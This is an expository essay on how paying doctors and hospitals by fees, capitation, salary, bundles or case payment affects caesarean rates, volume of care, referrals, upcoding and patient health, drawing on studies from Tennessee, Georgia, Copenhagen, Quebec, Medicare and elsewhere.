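Tennessee's Medicaid programme combines a blended rate with a bundle. According to MACPAC's *Tennessee Perinatal Episode of Care Model* (2021), insurers pay providers as care is delivered, with the same base rate for vaginal and caesarean births. Once a year, they adjust the payments according to the cost of the whole episode and whether the provider met quality standards. The scheme excludes about 30 per cent of episodes, including those with extremely high costs and those handled by specialists in high-risk pregnancy. This makes it less likely to penalise doctors for difficult cases, but also leaves many births outside the incentive.

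According to HCP-LAN's *Establishing Maternity Episode Payment Models*, Ohio introduced a similar bundle partly to make measures such as caesarean rates more transparent. *Alternative Payment Models for Pregnancy Care*, a 2025 conference abstract by Stone, Chesnokova and colleagues, compared births in Tennessee and Ohio with those in four other states, using data on 2.2 million Medicaid births from 2009 to 2019. It found no significant change in how early women began prenatal care or how often they needed a blood transfusion at delivery. The transfusion result is mildly reassuring about undertreatment, but the main outcomes did not include caesareans, so the study does not show whether the bundles reduced them.

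Capitation should discourage caesareans more strongly, because the provider bears the extra cost of surgery. But Zahroh and colleagues report that caesareans may have increased after the Chinese city of Wuxi introduced a capitation-based scheme for maternity care. The reform also ended women's payments towards their care, so it could have raised demand for surgery while reducing hospitals' incentive to provide it. The study compared births before and after the reform, so it can't separate these two effects.

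### Targets, bonuses and penalties

Iran's Health Transformation Plan set limits on caesarean rates, paid bonuses to health workers, removed charges for mothers and improved maternity wards. Zahroh and colleagues found seven studies of the plan. Two reported possible reductions in caesareans, one a possible increase and one no change, while the other three were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Even where caesareans fell, the decline is hard to attribute to the bonuses because mothers' costs and the wards changed too.

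Georgia relied more on penalties, and from January 2018 it fined hospitals that missed their targets for reducing caesareans. In *Changes in cesarean section rates after introduction of a punitive financial policy*, Nedberg, Manjavidze and colleagues (2022) compared births in 2017 with those after the policy began, using records of 150,534 births, nearly every birth in the country. Zahroh and colleagues classify the result as a possible reduction in caesareans, along with more induced labours and more births with forceps or vacuum. The policy covered the whole country, so there were no unaffected Georgian hospitals for comparison.

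Targets also give obstetricians a financial reason to delay a necessary caesarean or send a high-risk woman elsewhere. Zahroh and colleagues warn of this danger and cite the Georgian study. Turkey's health ministry, for example, paid health workers in full only if their caesarean rate was no higher than 15 per cent. Suppose an obstetrician has performed 15 caesareans in 100 births. If the next woman needs one and he performs it, his rate rises to 15.8 per cent and he loses pay, whereas under equal fees he would earn the same for either type of birth.

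Caesareans fell in Turkey, although the evidence is of very low certainty. South Korea tried smaller incentives, raising or cutting hospitals' fees by 1 to 5 per cent depending on how well they performed, and caesareans increased.

### A programme that relied less on pay

*The Labor Market and Health Impacts of Reducing Cesarean Section Deliveries* (Miller, Persson and colleagues, 2025) studied a mainly non-financial programme in California aimed at low-risk women having their first baby. Using birth records linked to earnings, it found that mothers exposed to the programme were 8 per cent less likely to have a caesarean, with no adverse effects on health. It also found some evidence that these mothers were more likely to return to their previous employer, although the benefits at work faded.

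In relative terms, this reduction is about three times as large as Lombardy's but smaller than Minnesota's. Mothers exposed to the programme who later had a second child were also less likely to have a caesarean or a premature birth with that child, so counting only first births probably understates the programme's benefits.

The review also covered six broader programmes that combined official policies with measures such as audits, training or public reporting. Five of them may have reduced caesareans. The exception, in Catalonia, included updated guidelines and staff training but no explicit way of holding hospitals to account. Some of the programmes, including Georgia's, used financial rewards or penalties, so their results don't cleanly separate the effect of paying doctors differently from the effect of supporting them differently. Such programmes can also be expensive, and the only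 one with cost data, in Brazil, was not cost-effective.

### Why did equal payments change so little?

Although the Californian plan paid the same fee for caesarean and vaginal deliveries, caesareans may still have been more profitable for obstetricians with other patients waiting. However, Keeler and Fok considered doctors' costs similar for the two procedures.

A caesarean usually costs a hospital more than a vaginal birth because it requires an operating theatre, an anaesthetist and a longer stay. Equal payments should therefore have made vaginal births more profitable for hospitals in Taiwan and Lombardy. In Lombardy, the hospitals with the fewest spare beds reduced their caesarean rates by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in the others, which suggests that they took these costs into account.

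The demands on doctors' time could still explain Taiwan's weak response. The ratio of unplanned caesareans to vaginal births was about 37 per cent lower in Taiwan's large medical centres than in its clinics, many of which have a single obstetrician. A doctor working alone can't hand a slow labour to a colleague. But small clinics also have less emergency support, so their doctors may operate earlier to be safe.

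The effect of a payment also depends on who receives it. Salaried doctors in Lombardy gained nothing directly when their hospitals earned an extra €70. Barili and colleagues cite a study of American births by Foo and colleagues (2017) that compared payments to doctors with payments to hospitals. A $420 increase in the doctor's extra fee for a caesarean raised the odds of one by 12 per cent, while a $5,805 increase in the hospital's extra payment raised them by 31 per cent. Per dollar, the doctor's fee had more than five times the effect of the hospital's payment.

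A comparison of two Italian regions also suggests that the extra payment for caesareans had little effect on how many were performed. Before the reform, Veneto paid its hospitals 58 per cent more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, while Lombardy paid only about 4 per cent more. Yet their caesarean rates in 2004 were similar, at 27.2 per cent in Veneto and 26.5 per cent in Lombardy. Minnesota changed the payments to both hospitals and clinicians, which may be one reason its reform had a larger effect.

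Hospitals can also respond to prices by upcoding. In 2010 the Italian region of Piedmont raised all its hospital payments by up to 4 per cent, depending on the hospital, but caesareans still paid more than vaginal births. Di Giacomo, Piacenza and Siciliani (2017), in *Do Public Hospitals Respond to Changes in DRG Price Regulation?*, studied 216,760 births and found no effect on the caesarean rate. But in the hospitals with the largest increase, the share of births recorded as complicated rose by five percentage points for caesareans and two for vaginal births.

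Di Giacomo and colleagues interpret this as upcoding, but only two hospitals received the largest increase, and the bonus for recording a complicated caesarean rose by just €52, from €1,260 to €1,312. The effect for vaginal births also disappeared when they allowed each hospital its own trend. Barili and colleagues looked for similar recoding in Lombardy, where hospitals were still paid more for complicated births, and found none. Upcoding can reduce what an insurer saves, but it doesn't explain why caesarean rates barely changed, because a hospital can't easily record surgery as a vaginal birth.

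Habit could explain Minnesota's gradual decline, since obstetricians who have operated on slow labours for years may need time to become comfortable with waiting. This explanation fits Lombardy poorly, because doctors there changed quickly and then went back. Barili and colleagues suggest that other reasons for operating became more important again once doctors had got used to the new payments.

The habit of repeating a caesarean at the next birth is more durable. In Taiwan, Lo found that 37.4 per cent of second births were caesareans, but the rate of first-time caesareans in this group was only 11.8 per cent. Most of the operations were therefore repeats, which equal fees could do little to reduce in the short run.

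## How does care differ under fees, capitation and salary?

A new contract changes what doctors earn from every visit, test and referral, so it could affect care more than equal payments, which changed what they earned from one operation. Its effect is harder to study, though, because doctors often choose their contracts. A doctor who likes to spend a long time with each patient loses money under fee-for-service and may look for a salaried post. So if salaried doctors provide fewer services, part of the difference may have existed before they took salaried posts.

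In 1999 Quebec allowed many hospital specialists, who earned mostly fees, to switch to a mixed contract of daily payments and reduced fees. Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, compared 423 specialists who switched with 1,697 who stayed on fees. In 2000 the switchers billed for 19 per cent less care, measured at constant prices, but they had already billed for 15 per cent less before the reform, despite working slightly longer hours. After accounting for permanent differences between doctors, Dumont and colleagues estimated that the new contract reduced volume by about 6 per cent, so a simple comparison in 2000 would have overstated the effect about threefold.

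Doctors on fees may provide more care partly because their patients need more. Rudmik and colleagues cite an American study in which people with stable chronic diseases were 36 per cent more likely to switch from doctors on capitation to doctors on fees.

Selection can also hide an effect of payment. In a University of Washington study of American medical groups, Douglas Conrad and colleagues were surprised to find no significant differences between ways of paying individual doctors. Pay may matter little among doctors in the same group, who share habits and supervisors. But the same result could arise if groups with hard-working doctors tended to pay salaries, which would offset any effect of fees.

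### When doctors gain or lose fees

A small American trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning paediatric residents, who are doctors training as children's specialists, to either a salary or a fee per visit in the same clinic (Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin, 1987). The residents on fees saw their patients more often, mainly for check-ups of healthy children. American guidelines set a schedule for these check-ups, so the researchers could tell which visits were useful and which were surplus. The residents on fees missed fewer of the recommended visits but scheduled more visits than the guidelines called for, so fees reduced undertreatment and increased overtreatment.

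A Danish reform offers evidence on established doctors who did not choose their contracts. Until October 1987, general practitioners (GPs) in the city of Copenhagen were paid by capitation. They then moved to the scheme the rest of Denmark already used, in which about a third of income came from capitation and two-thirds from fees. For *Changing remuneration systems* (1990), Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues asked city GPs to record a week's work in March 1987, March 1988 and November 1988. The comparison group was GPs in the surrounding county, who had mixed payment throughout. The table shows rates per 1,000 registered patients, with March 1987 set at 100.

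| | City, March 1988 | County, March 1988 | City, November 1988 | County, November 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts with patients | 111.7 | 106.0 | 104.2 | 104.0 |
| Diagnostic services with a new fee in the city | 138.1 | 105.3 | 159.5 | 107.6 |
| Curative services with a new fee in the city | 194.6 | 106.0 | 194.8 | 115.0 |

Contacts rose a little faster in the city at first, but the difference had disappeared by November. The services that now earned a fee rose much more and stayed high. Relative to the county, diagnostic services increased by 48 per cent and curative services by 69 per cent.

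Only 71 of the city's 265 GPs provided complete data, and all of them had volunteered. They also counted their own services, and some may have recorded procedures more carefully once they earned a fee for them. Neither problem is likely to explain a near doubling of curative services.

By November 1988, the city's GPs were also making 23 per cent fewer referrals to specialists and 32 per cent fewer to hospitals. A GP paid by capitation saves time and loses no income by referring a patient, whereas one paid by fees gives up the payment for a service he could have provided himself. Rudmik and colleagues describe a study by Iversen and Lurås of the opposite change in Norway, from fees to a capitation-based scheme. Doctors there referred more patients for services they could have provided themselves.

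Some of the additional procedures in Copenhagen therefore replaced specialists' work. Flierman (1991), in *Changing the payment system of general practitioners*, emphasises that referrals fell by only a quarter while diagnostic services rose by two-thirds and curative services by four-fifths. But these percentages have different bases, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the new work replaced referrals. If a practice performs 10 curative services and makes 30 referrals a week, these changes mean eight more services and seven or eight fewer referrals, so almost all the new work could be care that specialists used to provide. If the practice instead performs 30 services and makes 10 referrals, most of the new work is additional.

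Krasnik and colleagues thought that doctors adjusted to the new scheme partly because they were aiming for a target income. *Starve the Doctor* (Jensen 2009), a working paper on the same reform, reports that city GPs had earned about 8 per cent less than their county colleagues before the reform and that the gap then narrowed. Doctors who had caught up could afford to see patients less often, which would explain why contacts fell back. But they would also have had less reason to perform procedures for a fee, and the number of procedures did not fall.

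### What Quebec's mixed contract bought

The Quebec contract resembles the mix of a lump sum and partial repayment that Ellis and McGuire recommend based on their model. A specialist received 300 Canadian dollars for each half-day of three and a half hours in hospital, plus an average of 41 per cent of the usual fee for services that still carried a fee. Many follow-up visits no longer earned a fee. Work in private clinics or outside weekday hours usually still earned the full fee. A hospital department could join only if all its members voted in favour.

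Dumont and colleagues estimated how the contract changed the work of those who adopted it:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Volume of billed services | −6.15% |
| Hours spent on patients | −2.57% |
| Hours spent on teaching and administration | +7.92% |
| Hours spent on research | −14.72% |
| Total working hours | −2.05% |
| Income | +8.05% |

The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the reform, and a test using a false reform date of 1998 found no effect. The estimates apply to specialists who wanted the contract, so they don't predict what would happen if Quebec imposed it on everyone.

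The response is small, considering that fees fell by more than half. It is also a weak test of inducement, because ordinary profit-seeking would have had the same result. The specialists' margins fell while their incomes rose, so the substitution effect and the income effect both gave them less reason to press patients to accept care.

Much of the reduction came from two specialties. Volume fell by 12.8 per cent among paediatricians and 10.7 per cent among general surgeons, but by only 3.3 per cent when Dumont and colleagues excluded both specialties. The paediatricians spent almost three fewer hours a week in private clinics, which accounts for most of their reduction. They may have seen fewer patients while giving each the same advice as before.

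The province had hoped that doctors would spend longer with each patient. Volume fell by a larger percentage than clinical hours, so Dumont and colleagues calculated that time per service rose by 3.58 per cent. The increase was larger among women (6.39 per cent) than among men (2.84 per cent). But when they used GPs on fees as the comparison group, volume and hours fell by almost the same percentage, leaving no increase in time per service. The GPs' hours had followed a different trend before the reform, so the first estimate is more reliable, though it includes time between patients as well as time with them.

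Quebec paid each doctor who switched payment schemes about $17,000 more a year. These doctors provided less billed care and spent about half an hour more a week on teaching and administration. New schemes often come with higher pay, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the payment method from the effect of the amount. Rudmik and colleagues report that a family doctor in Ontario would have earned $328,000 under a capitation contract, compared with average fee income of $226,200 for a practice of the same size.

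### Was it the right care?

A lower volume of care could mean less waste or more neglect. In one controlled study listed by Healthcare Economist, patients under capitation were less likely than patients under fees to receive the recommended number of visits. Hickson and colleagues found the same kind of undertreatment among salaried residents.

The table also lists a finding that doctors on capitation used fewer specialist and hospital services, whereas GPs in Copenhagen and Norway referred more patients under capitation. The findings probably differ because capitation contracts cover different services. If the lump sum has to cover specialist care, each referral costs the practice money. If someone else pays for that care, a referral is the practice's least expensive way to deal with a time-consuming problem.

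For vaccination and screening, the payment scheme seems to matter less than how a practice works. *The Linkages Between Reimbursement and Prevention* (Zwaagstra Salvado, van Elten and van Raaij, 2021) describes a Canadian study by Dahrouge and colleagues that compared practices paid by fees, salary and two kinds of capitation. The differences between schemes were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the doctors and the organisation of their practices. Practices did better if they had a female family doctor, fewer than 1,600 patients per doctor or an electronic reminder system.

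However, that adjustment may have removed part of the effect of pay. For instance, capitation rewards long patient lists. If long lists lead to missed vaccinations, comparing only practices with lists of the same length leaves out one way capitation causes harm. The study also compared practices at a single point in time, so it could not follow doctors through a change of contract.

Zwaagstra Salvado and colleagues concluded from 27 studies and interviews that neither fees nor salary consistently leads to more prevention. Fees seem to suit services that are easy to specify in a contract, such as immunisation. Fees give doctors less reason to manage chronic illness well, since much of that work is hard to break into billable items.

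Evidence on salaried doctors is also mixed. In England, Gosden and colleagues (2003) found that salaried GPs had fewer patients, held shorter consultations and prescribed less. Yet salaried practices scored higher on seven of 13 clinical aspects of quality, while practices on other schemes scored higher on two. Rudmik and colleagues, who describe this study, also cite Canadian research from 1983 in which salaried doctors carried out more cancer screening than doctors paid by fees. Two later North American studies found no difference in preventive care. Doctors in these studies may have chosen salaried work because they wanted to practise differently, so the higher scores can't be credited to salary alone.

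### What happened to patients' health?

Few of these studies measured health, but Jensen did, using the Copenhagen reform to study a sample of first-born babies from 1982 to 1992. Babies whose mothers had a GP on capitation during pregnancy were less healthy than those whose mothers had a GP on mixed payment. They weighed 1.5 per cent less and were 39 per cent more likely to be premature. They were also 20 to 25 per cent less likely to receive the best score in the standard checks one and five minutes after birth.

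If true, this is a serious harm from undertreatment. But the effect on premature births is surprisingly large, equivalent to an increase from 50 in 1,000 babies under mixed payment to about 70 under capitation. Danish law entitled every pregnant woman to three visits to a doctor and five to a midwife, however her GP was paid, so the reform could affect only part of her care.

Jensen found the harm only among mothers under 27, and suggested that younger mothers benefit most when a GP does more than the standard minimum. The city's GPs also earned more after the reform, which could have improved their care however they were paid. The city and the county may also have changed in other ways over the decade, although the results held up in two further tests for differing trends.

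The paper also uses Krasnik and colleagues' results to estimate that induced demand accounts for 37 per cent of medical services in Denmark. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's main finding, because if the additional care made babies healthier, and the doctors expected it to, then it was not induced demand under McGuire's definition.

The Quebec evidence on health concerns readmissions. In another study reviewed by Zwaagstra Salvado and colleagues, Échevin and Fortin found that the mixed contract lengthened hospital stays by 0.28 days, or 4.2 per cent, but patients were no more or less likely to be readmitted. The specialists' slower pace therefore used more bed days without a visible benefit, though there was no sign of harm in readmissions.

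The table sets out the findings by scheme.

| Scheme | Quantity of care | Appropriateness | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service, alone or added to capitation | More visits in the American trial; more procedures and fewer referrals in Copenhagen | Fewer missed check-ups, but more surplus ones | Healthier newborns in Copenhagen, from one working paper |
| Capitation | Fewer procedures; more referrals where others pay for them | Fewer recommended visits; little clear difference in prevention | Little evidence beyond the same working paper |
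| Salary | Fewer visits; fewer prescriptions in England | More missed check-ups in the trial; higher quality scores in England | No direct evidence in these studies |
| Daily payment plus reduced fees | 6% fewer billed services in Quebec | Perhaps more time per service | Readmissions unchanged |

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has reviewed this evidence twice. *Capitation, salary, fee-for-service and mixed systems of payment* (2000), by Gosden and colleagues, looked for randomised trials and controlled comparisons of primary care doctors before and after a change in pay, and found only four studies that qualified. According to Jensen, all four concluded that doctors provide less care under fixed payments than under fees or bonuses.

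Twenty-one years later, in *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*, Jia and colleagues reviewed 27 studies covering a wider range of outpatient care. According to Cochrane's summary, a payment method can encourage providers to deliver more of particular services, including unnecessary ones. Jia and colleagues rated the evidence on patients' health as very low certainty, meaning that the true effects could be very different from those the studies report. They were also uncertain whether a change of scheme would have similar effects if doctors did not receive extra money with it. This matters to an insurer hoping to save money by copying Quebec, where the doctors who switched earned 8 per cent more.

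The evidence on paying organisations is no better. Cochrane's *Payment methods for outpatient care facilities* found that research on schemes other than pay for performance was lacking or of very low certainty.

### Testing payment schemes in the laboratory

In experiments with hypothetical patients, researchers can assign the payment scheme. Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) paid some medical students by fees and others by capitation, and asked them to choose how many services to give each patient on a list. According to Keser and colleagues, the students on fees provided more services and tended to overtreat, while those on capitation tended to undertreat.

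These choices affect real patients because the experimenters convert the imaginary patients' benefits into charitable donations. In Keser and colleagues' version, each student chose a charity for cancer, multiple sclerosis or Parkinson's disease, and the group raised about 240 Canadian dollars, or roughly $10 per student. A student who gave a patient the wrong amount of care to earn more therefore reduced the donation to the charity they had chosen.

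Before deciding, the students see a table with their own profit and the patient's benefit for each quantity from zero to ten. Keser and colleagues took their cost formula from the original experiment, in which providing q services costs the doctor 0.1 × q² units of experimental money. Suppose a patient does best with five services, and has an illness for which the fee is about 1.80 per service:

| Services | Doctor's profit under fees | Doctor's profit under capitation of 12 |
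|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 5 (best for the patient) | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

Under fees, the doctor gains 1.8 by providing twice as much care as the patient needs. Under capitation, he gains 2.5 by providing none.

The experiment avoids the main difficulty with medical records, because a student who can see that five services are best and provides ten has knowingly acted against the patient's interests. But the student doesn't have to persuade the patient, who accepts whatever he provides. The discomfort that holds doctors back in the McGuire–Pauly model is also probably weaker when the patient is represented by a row of numbers. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way each scheme pushes doctors than of how far.

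Practising doctors might also behave differently from students. Reif, Hafner and Seebauer (2020), in *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes*, tested both groups. One participant played the doctor, another the patient and a third the insurer. The patient could win 90 units of experimental money. The participant playing the doctor reported how ill the patient was, received a treatment budget from the insurer and decided how much of it to spend.

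Honest reporting led to undertreatment of moderately ill patients. Each needed four services at 15 units apiece, but an accurate report brought a budget of only 45 units, enough for three services, which gave the patient a 65 per cent chance of winning the 90 units. If the doctor exaggerated the illness, the budget rose to 90 units, and four services gave the patient a 95 per cent chance. The exaggeration gained the patient 27 units on average and cost the insurer 45.

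In the experiment by Reif and colleagues, participants sometimes provided too little care because they took the insurer's losses into account. A doctor may therefore undertreat a patient even when he earns nothing from it. Under one of the two payment schemes compared, the doctor received a flat 50 units and the insurer's budget covered the costs, so he had no personal reason to economise. Reif and colleagues call this scheme capitation, but it works more like a salary.

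The doctors in the experiment behaved much like students given the same instructions in medical language. Students were somewhat less generous to patients when the instructions used neutral labels such as "Participant A". Medical language seems to remind people how a doctor should behave, so it may lead students to act as they expect doctors to.

Earlier comparisons of doctors and students had mixed results. Reif and colleagues cite one in which doctors made similar choices to business and economics students, and another in which doctors provided less benefit to patients than students did. There is therefore little support for the idea that these experiments overstate the influence of money merely because most participants are students.

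## Do fixed budgets curb overtreatment?

A hospital or medical group that receives a fixed sum for a patient's care loses money on each additional service, as the students on capitation did in the laboratory experiments. How it responds depends on how much care the sum covers.

Suppose a woman of 78 has a hip replacement for arthritis. If the insurer pays the hospital a fixed sum for her stay, the hospital saves money by moving her to a nursing facility on the third day, and the insurer then pays the facility separately. If one price covers the operation and the next 90 days, the hospital pays for the nursing facility and has reason to send her home with visits from a physiotherapist. But the hospital is still paid only if a surgeon operates. If a medical group has a yearly budget for all her care, the operation also comes out of that budget, so the group gains if she manages with exercise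 and painkillers. She may do well without surgery, or spend two years in pain. The group can also gain by recording her as sicker than she is, if the insurer gives larger budgets for sicker patients.

### Did shorter hospital stays harm patients?

Before Medicare introduced case payment in 1983, it reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so hospitals had little reason to send patients home early. Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-Based Prospective Payment System*, studied about 14,000 Medicare patients with one of five serious conditions. Between 1981–82 and 1985–86, the average stay fell by 24 per cent. After adjustment for how ill patients were on admission, the share who died within 30 days fell from 16.5 to 15.4 per cent, and the share who died within 180 days hardly changed.

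Most of the lost hospital days were therefore probably unnecessary, but some patients left too soon. In a companion paper, *Prospective Payment System and Impairment at Discharge*, Kosecoff, Kahn and colleagues (1990) found that 15 per cent of patients who went home were unstable when they left, up from 10 per cent before the change. Of the patients who left hospital unstable, 16 per cent died within 90 days, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

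The death rates can't rule out this kind of harm. Even if early discharge caused the whole six-point difference, five more unstable patients in every 100 would add only 0.3 deaths per 100 patients. Medical improvements over the same years could easily have hidden an increase that small, and Medicare changed its payments almost everywhere at once, which left few hospitals for comparison.

### Better-paid codes for the same care

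Shorter stays reduce a hospital's costs, and upcoding raises its revenue. Dafny (2005) studied upcoding in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, using a 1988 reform that changed prices for 43 per cent of Medicare admissions. Many diagnoses had a pair of codes. Cardiac arrhythmia, for example, had one code for patients who were at least 70 or had complications, and another for younger patients without complications (NBER, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*). The reform removed the age rule, so only patients with complications still qualified for the better-paid code.

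This widened the gap between the two prices. Suppose 40 patients with complications cost $6,000 each to treat, 40 older patients without complications cost $4,000, and 20 younger ones without complications cost $3,500. If Medicare sets each price at the average cost of the patients under that code, the prices are:

| | Better-paid code | Other code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the age rule | $5,000 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
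| Without the age rule | $6,000 | $3,833 | $2,167 |

Hospitals now receive $667 more for recording a complication, although patients cost no more to treat. Dafny found that hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. She found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with these diagnoses, and the patients did not receive more intensive or better care.

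Medicare paid more for the same care, though some of the new codes were probably accurate. Under the age rule, a hospital gained nothing by recording a 75-year-old's complications, so it may have left them out. But a hospital that only wanted accurate records would have had no reason to concentrate on the diagnoses with the largest price increases.

### Keeping patients until the payment rises

American long-term care hospitals treat people who need weeks of hospital care, for instance to come off a ventilator. *Did Site-Neutral Payment for Long-Term Care Hospitals Reduce Financial Incentives* (2025) explains that Medicare pays these hospitals a lump sum per stay, but much less if the patient leaves before a threshold day that depends on the diagnosis. The reduction keeps hospitals from collecting the full amount for a brief stay, but it also gives them a financial reason to keep patients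 until the threshold. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, put the jump in payment at about $13,500. If a patient is ready to leave three days before the threshold and each day costs the hospital $1,500, it gains $9,000 by keeping her until then.

Discharges rise sharply once patients pass the threshold. *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2018) found this pattern more often in for-profit hospitals, in those acquired by a leading chain and in those that shared a site with another hospital. Einav and colleagues found that the patients who left just after the threshold were relatively healthy, which suggests that hospitals had kept people who could have left earlier. They found no convincing evidence that the timing affected deaths.

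This is overtreatment under a fixed payment, and the payment schedule caused it. Einav and colleagues estimate that a different schedule could save Medicare about $2,100 per admission, or 5 per cent, without leaving the hospitals worse off. Medicare and the hospitals can both gain because unnecessary days cost the hospitals money too.

Many of these patients may not have needed a long-term hospital at all. In *Long-Term Care Hospitals*, Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023) studied what happened when such a hospital opened in a new area. Most of its patients would otherwise have gone to skilled nursing facilities, which provide similar care for much less money, and they did no better in the hospital on any outcome the researchers could measure. Changing the threshold would not prevent those admissions, because the hospital would still be paid for each one.

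### Case payment in a Chinese city

In January 2018 a large city in southern China adopted a form of case payment with more than 10,000 categories, where DRG systems usually have fewer than 1,000. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Variations in the impact of the new case-based payment reform*, studied its effects using about five million hospital stays. Each category carries a number of points, and all the city's hospitals share one annual budget:

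value of a point = city budget ÷ total points of all hospitals

Suppose ten equal hospitals share 100 million yuan and each records a million points, so each receives 10 million. If one hospital records 10 per cent more points, its share rises to about 10.9 million at the others' expense. If all ten do it, each receives 10 million again, and any hospital that then returns to its old coding receives about 9.2 million. The city's total spending stays at 100 million, but every hospital has a reason to treat patients in high-point categories or to record them there.

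Spending per stay had been falling by 0.6 per cent a month before the reform. It then jumped by about 6 per cent and began to rise by roughly 0.5 per cent a month. Deaths in hospital did not change significantly overall, and the average stay was about a third of a day longer at first. Tang and colleagues think public and high-level hospitals began to take sicker patients who needed more intensive treatment. The average score for patients' other illnesses rose by 22 per cent, but fuller recording of those illnesses could also explain the increase.

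The study had no comparison city, and the reform replaced a flat rate per admission, not fee-for-service. The city had paid that rate up to a yearly limit for each hospital, and hospitals tended to turn patients away when they reached the limit. The old scheme probably left some people undertreated, so part of the rise in spending may have paid for necessary care. The new categories also depend partly on which procedure the patient has, so a hospital earns more points for a more complex procedure, which brings back some of the incentive of fee-for-service.

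### One price for a new hip or knee

Medicare's joint-replacement programme, which began in 2016, provides the best evidence on bundled payment because Medicare chose the participating metropolitan areas at random. Hospitals in those areas became responsible for spending on each hip or knee replacement from admission until 90 days after discharge. Medicare kept paying every provider as before, then compared the total with a target price. Hospitals whose total was below the target could receive a bonus if they met quality standards, and those above it eventually had to repay some of the difference.

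*Two-Year Evaluation of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* (Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues, 2019) compared about 280,000 operations in areas chosen for the programme with 377,000 elsewhere. The programme reduced Medicare's payments to hospitals and other institutions by $812 per operation, or 3.1 per cent, before bonuses. Most of the saving came from sending fewer patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities; the share sent there fell by a relative 5.9 per cent. Complications did not change significantly. Neither did the proportion of high-risk patients, so hospitals do not seem to have achieved the savings by avoiding frail people.

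Some of the stays in these facilities were therefore probably unnecessary. However, the results are all per operation, so they don't show whether the patient needed a new joint.

In 2018 Medicare made the programme voluntary in about half of the areas. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2022) found that hospitals were more likely to stay in the programme if they could earn bonuses without changing anything, or if they had already cut their spending a lot. When hospitals in the first group stay and the others leave, the insurer pays bonuses without saving any money on care.

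The next large programme, the compulsory Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), began in January 2026 and will run for five years in more than 700 hospitals. It covers joint replacement, surgery for hip fractures, spinal fusion, coronary bypass and major bowel surgery, and hospitals are responsible for spending until 30 days after discharge. The shorter period gives them less reason to prevent problems that appear in the second or third month. Its first year isn't over, so there are no full-year results. Spinal fusion will be worth watching because hospitals receive the bundled payment only if surgeons operate, and surgeons have much more choice about whether to operate on a painful back than on a broken hip.

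### Budgets for whole populations

A budget that covers all of a patient's care removes the reward for performing another operation. In 2009 the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts offered medical groups such a budget under its Alternative Quality Contract. Groups shared in savings and overspending, and could earn bonuses for quality scores. *Health Care Spending, Utilization, and Quality 8 Years into Global Payment* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2019) compares these groups' patients with people in other states. It estimates that, over eight years, spending on the patients of the first groups to join was 11.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

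In the early years, most of the saving came from lower prices, because doctors referred patients to cheaper hospitals and laboratories for the same care. Later the groups also used fewer laboratory tests, certain scans and emergency visits. Most quality measures improved more than they did elsewhere in the country. This is some reassurance that the groups were not cutting necessary care, but the comparisons did not adjust for differences between patients. The groups chose to join and may have expected to do well. In the groups' first years, the insurer paid them more in bonuses and shared savings than it saved on claims.

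The Medicare Shared Savings Program, which began in 2012, is a much larger scheme for groups of doctors and hospitals. In its early years, most groups did not have to repay overspending. McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues (2018), in *Medicare Spending after 3 Years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, found that by 2015, doctor-led groups that had joined in 2012 were spending $474 a year less per patient than they would have without the programme. Groups that included a hospital were spending only $169 less, and across all hospital groups the bonuses cancelled out Medicare's savings.

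A group that owns a hospital has less reason to prevent admissions than a doctor-led group does. Suppose a group prevents a $10,000 admission and keeps half of the saving. A doctor-led group gains $5,000. A group that owns the hospital also receives $5,000, but if treating the patient would have cost it $4,000, it gives up a $6,000 profit and ends up $1,000 worse off.

In *Performance in the Medicare Shared Savings Program After Accounting for Nonrandom Exit* (2019), Markovitz, Hollingsworth and colleagues found that doctors with the most expensive patients were more likely to leave the programme. Once the researchers allowed for these departures, they no longer found any savings.

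A lower total doesn't show which care the groups cut. *Changes in Low-Value Services in Year 1 of the Medicare Pioneer Accountable Care Organization Program* (Schwartz, Chernew and colleagues, 2015) is the most useful study of this question. It counted tests and procedures that seldom help patients in a smaller Medicare programme, for groups with more experience of managing budgets. In the first year, the groups provided 1.9 per cent fewer of these services than expected and spent 4.5 per cent less on them, so most of the unnecessary care continued.

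### How coding inflates a budget

Insurers multiply a group's budget by a risk score to adjust for how ill its patients are. A patient whose age and diagnoses predict costs 30 per cent above average has a score of 1.3, so the group receives 1.3 times the usual budget for that patient.

The diagnoses come from doctors' own records. Suppose a group has a budget of $10,000 per patient and spends exactly that. If it records enough extra diagnoses to raise its average risk score by 5 per cent, the budget becomes $10,500 and the group appears to have saved $500 per patient. That is slightly more than the doctor-led groups in the Medicare programme actually saved. Medicare limits how far a rising risk score can increase a group's target, but the limit also applies to groups whose patients have actually become sicker.

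The evidence of upcoding is strongest for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a risk-adjusted sum for each member. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had under traditional Medicare, where most payments to doctors did not depend on diagnoses. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Medicare's advisory commission reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

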